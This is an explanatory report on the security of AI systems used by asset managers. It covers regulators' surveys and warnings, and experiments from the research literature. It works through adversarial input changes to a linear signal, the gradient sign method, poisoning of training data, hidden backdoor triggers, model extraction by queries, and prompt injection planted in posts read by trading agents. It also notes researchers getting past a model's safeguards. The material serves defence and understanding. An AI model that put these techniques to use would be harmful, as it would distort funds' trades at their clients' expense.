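# Security of AI systems in asset management: attacks, adversarial testing, monitoring and access control

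## How asset managers use AI and where its security can fail

Asset managers, such as fund companies and hedge funds, invest money for clients. They use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, forecast returns, build portfolios and, increasingly, place orders. Securing these systems means preventing outsiders, employees and suppliers from stealing them, stopping them, or changing their output and therefore what a fund buys and sells. Much of this is ordinary computer security. The remaining risks are specific to machine learning, because a model learns its behaviour from data and a fund gets much of its data from people it does not know.

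An attacker who knows that a large fund is about to sell a stock can profit by selling first, and one who can cause the sale can also choose when it happens. Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that trades are also hard to reverse. In a market, one system's output quickly becomes another system's input.

A hypothetical fund manages $500 million and holds $40 million of it, or 8%, in one company's shares. The fund uses a trading agent, a system built on a language model that gathers information, decides on trades and may place orders through software tools. This fund's agent reads news and proposes orders.

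### One decision, from data to record

Suppose that on a Tuesday morning a news agency reports an official inquiry into the company. The fund's response passes through six steps.

| Step | What happens at the invented fund |
|---|---|
| Data | The agent collects the news report, the current share price and the company's latest filing. |
| Signal | A model lowers its forecast of the share's return over the next month from +2% to −1%. |
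| Portfolio construction | An optimizer, a program that weighs expected return against risk, cuts the target holding from 8% of the fund to 5%. |
| Risk and compliance check | Ordinary software compares the proposed $15 million sale with the fund's limits on orders and positions. |
| Order | Trading software splits the sale into smaller orders and sends them to a broker. |
| Record | The ledger stores the trades, their cost and the new holding of $25 million. |

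A signal is a model's forecast or score for a security that helps decide what to buy or sell. AI can be used at any of the six steps, though most people who talk about AI in investing have this one in mind. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a report by the international body of securities regulators based largely on surveys from 2024, describes firms that use machine learning to extract information from filings, economic data and social media, and to forecast prices and liquidity from past data. Regulators also saw asset managers use it to build portfolios and to monitor markets for when to rebalance. At later steps, firms use it to choose brokers and execution styles, and to search for suspicious transactions. Complex models are too slow for some trading.

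Another company's model may then handle the order. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a Nasdaq order type in which a machine-learning system sets how long an order must wait before it can trade. The system considers more than 140 data points and can adjust the wait every 30 seconds. The SEC accepted that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict the exact wait for a given stock. It approved the order type partly because Nasdaq had specified that the wait would stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds in most market conditions. A firm can likewise limit what its own models may do, even when nobody can predict exactly what they will do.

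*The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends keeping the program that produces signals separate from the optimizer, each with its own monitoring and fallback. It also recommends that firms log intended orders, parameter choices and actual costs. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) moves towards fuller automation by giving agents the whole analysis behind an institution's asset allocation, from market assumptions to portfolio construction, with a specialist agent for each of 21 construction methods. An illustrative run for March 2026 covered 18 liquid asset classes. Automation allows broader analysis because a chief investment officer can oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments, a limit that software doesn't have. Separating the programs helps security, though, because a corrupted signal still has to pass an order limit that the attacker has not touched.

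### Forecasting models, document readers and trading agents

A numerical forecasting model takes in numbers, such as prices and accounting ratios, and returns a number. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls such systems predictive AI and notes that they still make up most industrial applications. The model's output for a given input depends on its parameters, the numbers stored inside it after training. The same input typically gives the same output, so the fund can run last week's data through the model again and check whether it returns the same forecasts.

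Language models that read documents turn text into inputs for a portfolio process, such as a score for how bad the news of an inquiry is. Their output often varies from one run to the next, so a changed answer is weaker evidence of tampering. Developers can limit what these models do. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026) studies funds linked to commodities, using language models that interpret a fixed set of information. The models have no open news feed, run no searches and do not forecast returns directly. The base allocation, risk constraints and list of permitted assets are the same for every strategy compared. To mislead the models, an attacker would first have to get material into the fixed set of information.

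Trading agents can also act. IOSCO uses the Bank for International Settlements' definition of an agentic system as a language model with added planning, long-term memory and usually access to outside tools, which may include the ability to trade. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a trading agent into market intelligence, strategy, portfolio and ledger handling, and execution. It also distinguishes adaptive agents, which pick their own tools as they go, from procedural agents, which run through analysis, decision and order in a fixed sequence. The owner can put a check at a known point in a fixed sequence, but this is harder when the model may take a different route each day.

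Wang and Saxena distinguish "trader agents", which decide to buy, hold or sell, from "alpha miners", which only look for predictive signals and often pass them to a trader agent. The distinction matters less if nobody examines the signal before the trader agent acts on it.

The evidence on trading agents comes mostly from outside institutional asset management. The products that Wang and Saxena say are in use today, such as those from Robinhood and Nof1.ai, are for retail traders. In 2024, regulators told IOSCO that firms were considering or testing language models to help with trade execution but had not yet deployed them. The invented fund is therefore plausible but not typical.

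### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists classify harm by which property of a system an attack compromises, and NIST applies the same scheme to AI. The three cases below are hypothetical because NIST's taxonomy contains no asset-management incidents.

Confidentiality fails when restricted information leaks, including a model's parameters or the data behind it. (NIST uses the term "privacy", as machine learning research usually does.) If a departing analyst copies the fund's forecasting model, the original still works and the fund's next orders are still correct. But whoever holds the copy can run it on the same public data, work out that the fund will sell $15 million of the stock, and sell first. If that pushes the price down 1% before the fund trades, its clients lose $150,000 on the sale, and they may lose again on the next one. An attacker can sometimes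 steal a model without copying its file, by sending it queries and inferring from the answers how it works, which NIST calls model extraction.

An integrity violation makes a system work against its purpose, in the way the attacker wants. Suppose one parameter controls how much bad news lowers the forecast, and an intruder sets it to zero. On a day without bad news, the model's output is the same as before. On the Tuesday of the inquiry, the forecast stays at +2% and the fund keeps its full $40 million holding. If the share then falls 10%, the fund loses $4 million instead of the $2.5 million it would have lost on the smaller holding it should have had.

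Availability means that the people who rely on a system can reach it in time. The fund's agent runs on a language model that another company hosts, and at 9:30, as the New York market opens, the service does not respond. The stock drops 5% before the service comes back. The fund loses $2 million, including $750,000 on shares that it would already have sold. An attacker can cause this by sending the model queries that use up its computing time, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack, but an ordinary outage would cost the fund just as much.

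One failure can also lead to another. Attacks on a model are stronger when the attacker knows its parameters and design, so an attacker may steal a model first and use it to manipulate the firm's forecasts months later.

### Five points of entry

NIST classifies attackers partly by what they control: training data, the model, its live inputs, its source code, or just the ability to send it queries. For an investment firm, suppliers and connected tools are also worth listing separately, which gives five points of entry: live inputs, training data, the model and its parameters, connected tools, and suppliers.

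Live inputs are whatever the model takes in when it makes a decision. An attacker may use an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants, often without a person noticing anything odd. Language models are also exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which a document or post carries hidden instructions that the model reads and follows. An attacker can also spread false news. If a fund sells because of a story about an invented inquiry, the model may still have read the story correctly. Wang and Saxena distinguish such attacks on information sources from attacks on the agent itself. The distinction matters in practice because someone who attacks only the sources never enters the fund's systems, so the fund's security staff will find no trace of an intruder.

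Attacking a model through its training data is slower. NIST uses "data poisoning" only for planting false material in the data a model learns from, whereas Yan and colleagues also apply the term to false prices and news that an agent receives while it is running. Poisoned training data can degrade a model generally or spoil its answers in a few chosen cases. It can also install a backdoor, which is a pattern that changes the model's output whenever it appears later. A backdoored news model at the fund might score every company correctly until a particular phrase appeared in a press release. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the live input.

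The model and its parameters are the most direct target and usually the best guarded. An attacker can change a parameter, as with the zeroed parameter above, or change the code around the model, including the free software libraries that most machine learning depends on. An employee with legitimate access may be able to make these changes without any technical trick.

An agent uses connected tools to get prices, news and account balances, and to send orders to a broker. Yan and colleagues built attacks that replace the replies from price and news services, add fictitious trades to the agent's stored positions, or falsify the report that comes back after an order. If the invented fund's ledger shows $20 million of the stock when the true figure is $40 million, an agent aiming for an 8% holding will reason correctly from the false figure and buy another $20 million. The fund then has 12% of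 its money in one company.

Suppliers can affect all of the other four, because a fund may rent its data, models, computing and tools. IOSCO warns that heavy reliance on a few data aggregators could create a single point of failure, and that users often cannot find out what went into a supplier's training data. New versions of a commercial language model can behave differently from old ones, so a fund's agent may change even though no one at the fund changed it. Running a model on the fund's own hardware removes some of this exposure but brings more of the work in-house, which smaller firms may struggle to staff. Securities regulators also have no direct authority over most technology suppliers, and IOSCO could not clearly establish which types of model financial firms were using.

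### Attack, accident and ordinary error

A bad trade is poor evidence of an attack. The $15 million sale could result from a planted story, but it could equally result from a data supplier's misplaced decimal point or an employee loading last year's parameters by mistake. Or the inquiry may have been real and the model may have interpreted it correctly, but the share price rose anyway, in which case nothing failed and the forecast was wrong, as forecasts often are.

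NIST's taxonomy excludes inaccuracy and design flaws that involve no adversary. IOSCO covers these problems separately from attacks, including training data that no longer resembles the market, models that fit past data too closely, and language models that state falsehoods convincingly. A firm has to deal with both these problems and attacks, and some controls help with both. For example, a cap on order size limits the damage from a forged order or a misplaced decimal point. But attackers look for gaps in controls, so a system that has withstood years of accidents may still fail against the first attacker who studies it.

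A fund that looks only at its results can take years to tell an attack from bad luck. For example, a model might correctly predict the direction of a share on 53 days in 100, which can be worth a good deal of money, and an attacker might reduce that to 50. Chance variation is so large that the fund would need about 1,100 independent forecasts before the drop equalled two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. At one forecast per trading day, that is more than four years. To detect the attack sooner, the fund has to check the model's inputs and parameters and the orders it produces.

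### Three defences

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, a system's owner, or someone acting for the owner, deliberately tries to make the system fail. For example, the fund could put a fictitious inquiry into a copy of its news feed and see how much the agent tries to sell. Continuous monitoring checks a live model's inputs, parameters, outputs and orders for unexpected change. A daily comparison with the approved parameters would catch the zeroed parameter. Access control uses software to enforce rules on who or what may read, change or use a model, its data or its tools, so that the departing analyst cannot copy the model and the trading agent cannot rewrite the ledger.

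## Surveys and official assessments of dependence on AI

How much a fund needs these defences depends on what it uses AI for and who supplies the AI. The main British figures cover the whole financial sector, so they are only a rough guide to asset managers.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 21 November 2024, reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British asset managers. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Of these, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, compared with 58% and 14% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models, made up 17% of all uses.

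These headline results combine asset managers with the rest of the sector, and the sample is probably too small to give a precise figure for asset managers alone. If the 118 firms were a random sample, the 75% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points. If, for example, 15 of the firms were asset managers, the margin for that group would be about 22 points, which is too wide to tell whether half of them use AI or nearly all do.

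It's also unclear what "using AI" means for security, because a firm whose only AI tool summarises emails counts the same as a firm whose model sets every position. The 2022 edition asked about "machine learning" and the 2024 edition about "artificial intelligence", so part of the rise from 58% to 75% could come from the wording. A firm that didn't think of its chatbot as machine learning in 2022 might have reported it as AI two years later. The answers were also self-reported, and nearly half of the firms using AI told the Bank and the FCA that they only partly understood it, so it's doubtful that they could list all of it.

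A later survey by Lloyds, the British bank, has similar limits. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Financial Institutions Focus on AI as Productivity Surges* (2025) describes the sample as more than 100 senior leaders at large UK banks, asset and wealth managers, insurers and "financial sponsors", a term for private equity firms. Of these, 59% reported that AI had improved productivity, up from 32% a year earlier, and 33% that it was improving their clients' experience, up from 14%. These are executives' opinions about benefits, and they do not distinguish a fund that uses AI to draft client letters from one that uses it to choose shares.

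The Bank and the FCA opened a new survey in July 2026 and asked firms to respond by the end of that month (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). The 2024 survey responses predate all the models discussed below.

The evidence on autonomy is better, though it includes no figures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, finds that trading firms use the more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, and not for fully autonomous trading. This is consistent with what regulators told IOSCO in 2024. However, "trading firms" is a loose category and may not mean firms that invest for clients. The Bank says firms are cautious because they can't reliably predict what these systems will do, and because the systems are hard to check and limit when market relationships change quickly.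 It expects firms to rely on these systems more directly if the systems start to beat traditional models in tests.

AI can affect investment decisions even if it has no access to orders. If a language model writes the code that loads share prices at the invented fund, and the code shifts every price by one day, all the forecasts change. A person may still approve each order, but they see only the forecast, not the loading code.

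### Suppliers that many firms share

Outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses in the 2024 survey, up from 17% in 2022. *BoE/FCA*, a summary of the results by the law firm CMS, reports that the three largest suppliers account for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. These percentages don't measure how much a firm would lose without its supplier. They may also understate dependence, because a model that a fund built itself can still run on rented computers.

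The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, has treated reliance on a few suppliers as a key vulnerability since 2024. It returned to the subject in an October 2025 report based partly on a survey of how its member authorities monitor AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

Concentration matters even if the big suppliers are no less reliable than small ones. Suppose each of 100 funds loses its AI model on one trading day in 250, or about once a year. If all 100 use different suppliers that fail independently, five or more funds lose their models on the same day about once in 70 years. If 44 of them instead share one supplier with the same failure rate, all 44 lose their models on the same day about once a year. The average fund loses its model as often as before, but brokers, clients and the supplier's support staff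 have to deal with 44 affected funds at once.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, applies the same reasoning to attacks in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). According to the paper, a single flaw in widely used software leads to a cluster of successful attacks, because financial firms often run the same or very similar technology. The number of victims depends on the supplier's market share. An intruder can break into the supplier of 44 funds instead of breaking into each fund separately.

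Buying from two suppliers helps less if both depend on a third. Two language models may run in the same company's data centres or use the same free software library, and a fund may not know. EU law requires many financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may omit dependencies further down the supply chain, and some firms are exempt. The ESRB also points out that firms struggle to track their own use of AI, because it appears in internal agents, customer interfaces and products bought from others.

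The ESRB illustrates how large a shared failure can be with the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Estimates put the cost to the 500 largest US companies alone at more than $5 billion. The outage involved neither an attacker nor a language model, so it is evidence about shared software in general. A shared AI model can also fail less noticeably, by continuing to answer while its answers get worse, and funds that misread the same news may then sell at the same time.

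### When a supplier withdraws a model

In June 2026 customers of Anthropic, a US developer of language models, lost access to its newest models for reasons unrelated to a breakdown. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. New York time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Fortune (2026) reported that this included the company's non-citizen employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended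 access for all users.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic argued that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Customers, who had no part in the dispute, went without the models for 19 days, including 11 full trading days in New York.

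The damage to asset managers was probably small. Few funds can have built much on models that had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Losing a model that a fund had relied on for a year would be much worse.

A withdrawal also differs from an ordinary outage because nobody knows when it will end. On 12 June a fund could not have told its clients when, or whether, the model would return. It could have given the model's work to its analysts, if it still had enough of them. Switching to another model would have been quicker, but that can change what the fund buys and sells.

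Suppose the invented fund's agent proposes a sale whenever its news score, on a scale from −1 to +1, falls below −0.5. The withdrawn model would have scored news of the official inquiry at −0.6, but an older replacement scores it at −0.4. The agent is running again and all systems show as healthy, but the fund misses the $15 million sale, just as it did when an intruder set the parameter to zero. The fund could have avoided this by running both models on past news in advance and setting a separate threshold for each.

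Customers also got back a slightly different service. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It does so in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. A person at a keyboard can note the change, but a program that sends requests overnight has to record which model answered each one, or the fund won't be able to explain later why two similar requests got different results.

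Using Fable also reduces confidentiality. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If a fund's requests mention its holdings or the trades it is considering, a month of those requests is stored outside the fund.

Other restrictions affect some firms but not their competitors. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If an asset manager has analysts in London and New York, a future order could let one office use a model but not the other.

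All but one of the leading AI providers that the EU's financial sector uses are based outside the EU, and the ESRB concluded that European firms cannot take access to frontier models for granted. Its note of 7 July still described Anthropic's latest models as unavailable, although Fable 5 had been available again worldwide for six days.

### Warnings about AI-aided intrusion

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also matter to funds that use no AI, because intruders can use them. Several of the attacks described earlier, such as copying a forecasting model, zeroing one of its parameters or falsifying a ledger, are easy for someone already inside the fund's network. Breaking into the network is the hard part, and authorities now expect AI to make it easier.

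Much of their evidence comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In one test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. By the time of the ESRB's note, the newest models could complete all 32 on the same budget.

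On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement addressed to regulated firms and to market infrastructure such as clearing houses. They judged that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and do so faster and more cheaply. They said firms should fix software flaws sooner and more often, track flaws in their suppliers' software and free software, restrict access to their systems, and be able to recover quickly. They did not intend any of this as a new expectation, so a fund that already met the UK's rules acquired no new duties.

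The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) went further. Its main argument is that frontier AI models leave less time to install software corrections, or patches, before attackers can exploit the flaws they fix. When researchers find a flaw, the software's maker usually has 90 days to prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. Once the patch is out, an attacker can study what it changes to find the flaw. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn that knowledge into a working attack, and the ESRB estimates that it takes minutes or hours with a frontier model. A fund that spends a week testing each patch on its trading system is exposed for that week, but if it installs the patch untested, it risks causing an outage when the market opens.

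Too many patches could cause trouble even without an attacker. The governor of the Bank of England made this point in a letter to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He cited Anthropic's claim to have found 23,019 possible flaws in free software by 22 May. Somebody has to check whether each one is real, which adds to the burden.

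The authorities disagree somewhat about how severe cyber risk will be, largely about the next few years. *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026) announced that the ESRB's board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. The ESRB judges that attackers have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, but accepts that defenders should benefit more in the long run. Bailey was more guarded. He wrote that success in a simulation does not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended real target. He added that the strongest models were expensive to run at scale, that only trusted partners could use the most powerful versions, and that people seemed so far to have used them mostly for defence. He also warned that these limits might not last, and said the outcome depends on how fast firms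 fix their flaws, how fast criminals get hold of the models, and whether the next improvements help attackers more than defenders.

Neither side bases its case on measured losses. The ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited and assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios. In the mildest, which is the most relevant to asset managers, criminals target smaller banks, crypto firms and non-bank institutions (including investment funds) because they have weak security and assets that are easy to move.

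Smaller managers also pay proportionally more for protection, since much of the cost is fixed. If the invented $500 million fund charges 0.5% a year, it earns $2.5 million, and one security engineer at $250,000 costs 10% of that. For a manager with $50 billion and the same fee, the engineer costs 0.1% of revenue. Yet the most concrete demand so far is on large banks, with the European Central Bank telling the biggest ones in the euro area to draw up action plans by 31 October 2026. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, and its two other financial supervisory authorities backed the ESRB's warning, according to CMS's *ESRB*.

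Bailey also chairs the FSB, and wrote in that role on 28 August to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. By then he was calling AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system, as Seers reported for Reuters, and he noted that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports his fear that attacks could undermine confidence across markets, especially because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers". He asked governments to support the safe release of new models, and financial firms to ensure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack, according to the FSB (2026). The letter adds international weight to the Bank of England's view, but it is hardly independent confirmation,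 since Bailey signed both letters.

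## Theory: how an attack changes an investment decision, and when it pays

To profit from getting into a fund's network or getting a post in front of its models, an attacker has to change a trade, and the changed trade has to be worth more than the attack cost. A model with three inputs is enough to show how small the change can be. Whether an attack pays depends on costs and risks that researchers have rarely measured, though three experiments from 2020 to 2022 give some idea of them.

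### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

A threat model describes the attacker that a defender has in mind. NIST defines its own by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Experiments usually also limit what the attacker may change and by how much, because an attacker with no such limits can always succeed.

A targeted attack succeeds only if it causes one particular wrong decision, such as a sale, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong decision. Someone who has bet on a share falling needs a targeted attack, since they gain nothing if the fund buys more of it. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures targeted attacks by the attack success rate, which is the percentage of decisions the attack changes to the attacker's target, out of those that would otherwise have been different. Suppose a trading agent decides once a day for 100 days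 and would have sold on 40 of them anyway. If an attack turns 15 of the other 60 decisions into sales, its success rate is 25%. Some papers would count all 55 sales as successes, giving a rate of 55%.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. Many people who might attack a fund would fall in between. For example, a former employee may remember how the fund turns prices and filings into model inputs but not have the current parameters. NIST names finance among the fields where knowing how inputs are prepared matters. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but researchers study them to find out how much damage an attacker could do in the worst case.

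Access means which of the five entry points the attacker can use. Na and colleagues consider two attackers of trading agents. One can only plant material on websites that the agents read, while the other can tamper with the instructions of an agent inside the system, as an insider might. Neither can see the model's parameters.

The attacker's budget covers both money and how far the data can move before someone notices. Formally, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input x that produces the decision they want on x + δ, while no entry of δ is larger than a limit ε and the total cost stays within the budget.

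### A small change to a linear signal

Suppose the invented fund scores a share on three inputs, each scaled so that zero is normal: the tone of recent news (0.10), the growth of the company's debt (0.05) and the recent price trend (−0.15). The parameters are three weights, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2. The signal is s = w·x, which means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up:

s = (0.6 × 0.10) + (−0.4 × 0.05) + (0.2 × −0.15) = 0.06 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.01

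The fund buys when s is above zero and sells when it is below, so this is a buy.

An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.01 lowers s by reducing the inputs with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.09, 0.06, −0.16). The new signal is 0.054 − 0.024 − 0.032 = −0.002, and the fund sells. The attacker can move s by at most the limit times the sum of the weights with their signs ignored, here 0.01 × 1.2 = 0.012. Because s was originally 0.01, any limit above 0.01 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.0083, is enough to change the decision. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a general formula that uses twice this minimum, which turns s into −s.

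Random errors of the same size have much less effect. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would turn the buy into a sell. The gap widens as inputs are added. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why for image models. An attacker's changes all move the signal in the same direction, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while random changes mostly cancel and their typical effect grows only with the square root of that number. With 300 inputs of equal weight, the attacker moves the signal about 17 times as far as random noise does. A fund that has run its model for years on noisy data may therefore have learned very little about how the model would behave under attack.

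The three-input example makes the attack look easier than it may be, for two reasons. The original signal was barely a buy, and a signal of 0.10 would have needed changes ten times as large. The attacker also controlled all three inputs. An attacker who could influence only the news would have to lower its tone by more than 0.01 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.017, which is twice the change needed in each input when all three move together.

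The fund's rules for sizing trades also affect the damage. If it trades a fixed $5 million on every signal, moving s from 0.01 to −0.002 turns a $5 million purchase into a $5 million sale. If it trades $1 million for every 0.01 of signal, the same change turns a $1 million purchase into a $200,000 sale. The attack is equally easy in both cases, but it shifts the trade by $1.2 million under the second rule, about an eighth of the $10 million shift under the first.

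### Gradients and nonlinear models

In a neural network, the weight on one input can depend on the values of the others. For example, if the weight on news tone were 0.6 minus twice the price trend, it would be 0.9 for the share above and 0.3 for a share with a trend of +0.15.

An attacker can still calculate the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the output changes with each input at the current values. These rates are the weights in a linear model, and the attacker can calculate them for a neural network with the same method that developers use in training. The attacker then treats the network as linear near the current values and moves every input by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its rate. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It raised the error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also made a neural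 network misread 89.4% of altered digits, which supports their view that many networks behave almost linearly over short distances. Later methods take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Calculating a gradient exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who can only send queries can estimate it from the answers, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Outsiders usually can't query a fund's private model, but they can train a substitute on similar public data, attack the substitute, and hope the same change works on the real model. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between one answer and another.

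### Changing, copying and instructing a model

Poisoning the training data changes the model's weights but not its live inputs. Suppose the fund estimates the weight on news tone from 1,000 past records by dividing the sum of tone times later return by the sum of tone squared. If these sums are 6 and 10, the weight is 0.6. An attacker adds 20 false records, each with a strongly positive tone of 0.5 followed by a return of −30%. The sums become 3 and 15, and the weight falls to 0.2. If the other weights stay the same, today's accurate inputs now give a signal of −0.03, a sell. The false records make up about 2% of the data, but their extreme values have more influence on this kind of estimate.

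This attacker needs to add to or change the training data. A fund that takes returns from an exchange's records makes the attack harder, since an outsider can plant articles but can't easily falsify the share's later returns. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker can't change the labels, which here are the returns. A model that learns from people's ratings of news articles doesn't have this protection if the attacker can submit ratings.

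A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is harder to find by testing. In the linear signal, it could be a fourth input, equal to 1 when a press release contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −1. As long as nobody uses the phrase, forecasts and backtests (replays of the strategy on past data) are identical to those of a model without the backdoor. When the phrase appears, the signal for the share falls from 0.01 to −0.99. An attacker can plant the trigger through the training data, the parameters or the training code, and NIST notes that control of the code is a particular risk when a firm outsources training.

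Model extraction takes very few queries if the model is simple. A person who submits the inputs (1, 0, 0) to the linear model gets back 0.6, the first weight, and two more queries reveal the other two. If the service answers only "buy" or "sell", the attacker can hold two inputs fixed and search for the value of the third at which the answer changes. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold. A large neural network takes far more queries, and the copy is usually approximate. In asset management, the people best placed to do this are employees and the paying customers of firms that sell signals. Someone who can see only the fund's trades sees the model's outputs late and incompletely.

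Indirect prompt injection needs the least access, since anyone can publish a post. Na and colleagues, for example, append instructions to otherwise genuine social media posts. The attacker does not need to compute a gradient or slightly alter any number. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which such instructions still work on recent models.

### Early attacks on price models

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models through the order book, an exchange's public list of offers to buy and sell. An attacker can change the book by placing an order, which is technically legitimate. The models used one minute of Nasdaq data to predict whether the book's average price, weighted by number of shares, would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. They were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared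 with 33% for guessing. This advantage is small, but the researchers note that profitable models of this kind often have no more.

The simulated attacker could add orders near the best prices, up to a total value of $100,000. For Ford shares, the attack cut one neural network's accuracy from 36.6% to about 7%. The added orders made up 0.4% of the shares on the order book and would have required about $24,000 of capital. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. The attack cost under $1 on average, because few of the orders led to a trade and those that did gained about as often as they lost. Nvidia was much harder to attack because its shares then cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so the attacker could adjust the book only in coarse steps.

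Goldblum and colleagues called this first attack unrealistic because the attacker knew the model's parameters, the correct answer and the whole minute of data before placing the first order. They then designed one fixed sequence of orders in advance to produce a chosen forecast, and tested it on new data and other models. In tests on Ford stock, a sequence designed against one type of neural network changed 36% of that network's eligible forecasts, 40% of those from a different type of network that the attacker had not seen, and only 12% of those from a linear model.

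Even this version replays old data in which no other trader reacts to the attacker's orders. It also leaves out transaction fees and the law. The successful patterns resembled spoofing, in which a trader places orders to feign supply or demand, often intending to cancel them. The United States banned spoofing in 2010.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) falsified the prices a trading program receives, without changing the market itself. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, someone who has broken into a broker's systems, or someone who intercepts the connection between the broker and the program. The target models used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time. Using 120 samples from three days in January 2018, the researchers calculated a single pattern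 of changes to the prices that would push any forecast towards "rise", then tested it on data from the following six weeks.

The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 4 cents on a $141 share. With these changes, the models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size altered the proportion of "rise" forecasts by no more than two percentage points. The 92% includes cases in which the model would have predicted a rise anyway. If those were half of all cases, the attack success rate as defined above was about 84%. The pattern was least effective in the week of 2 to 8 February, when the market fell sharply.

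A change of 0.02% can matter because the models read price movements, which are small too. A share that typically moves 1% in a day moves only about 0.11% in five minutes, so the false part could be nearly a fifth of a normal five-minute movement. Patterns designed for one model also worked about as well on the others. The researchers attribute this to shared code for preparing the data, so the test is weaker evidence about rival firms that write their own.

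The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker controls the fund's price feed, which would mean having already broken through its ordinary security. The experiment also did not test whether the false forecasts would have earned the attacker any money. Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing prices from several brokers, which would expose the attack, but they warn of the expense and of mismatches caused by timing. Such mismatches matter more to a program trading within seconds than to a fund that rebalances monthly. Retraining the models on altered prices worked less well. When altered examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the false forecasts had fallen to about 70%, but accuracy on unaltered prices had dropped from nearly 70% to just under 60%.

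### One word in a tweet

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests models that combine tweets with prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets but can quote one with a single word replaced by a near-synonym. In one case, a tweet about the mining company BHP said that details would be "filled in" on Tuesday. Adding a copy that said "exercised in" changed the forecast from a rise to a fall.

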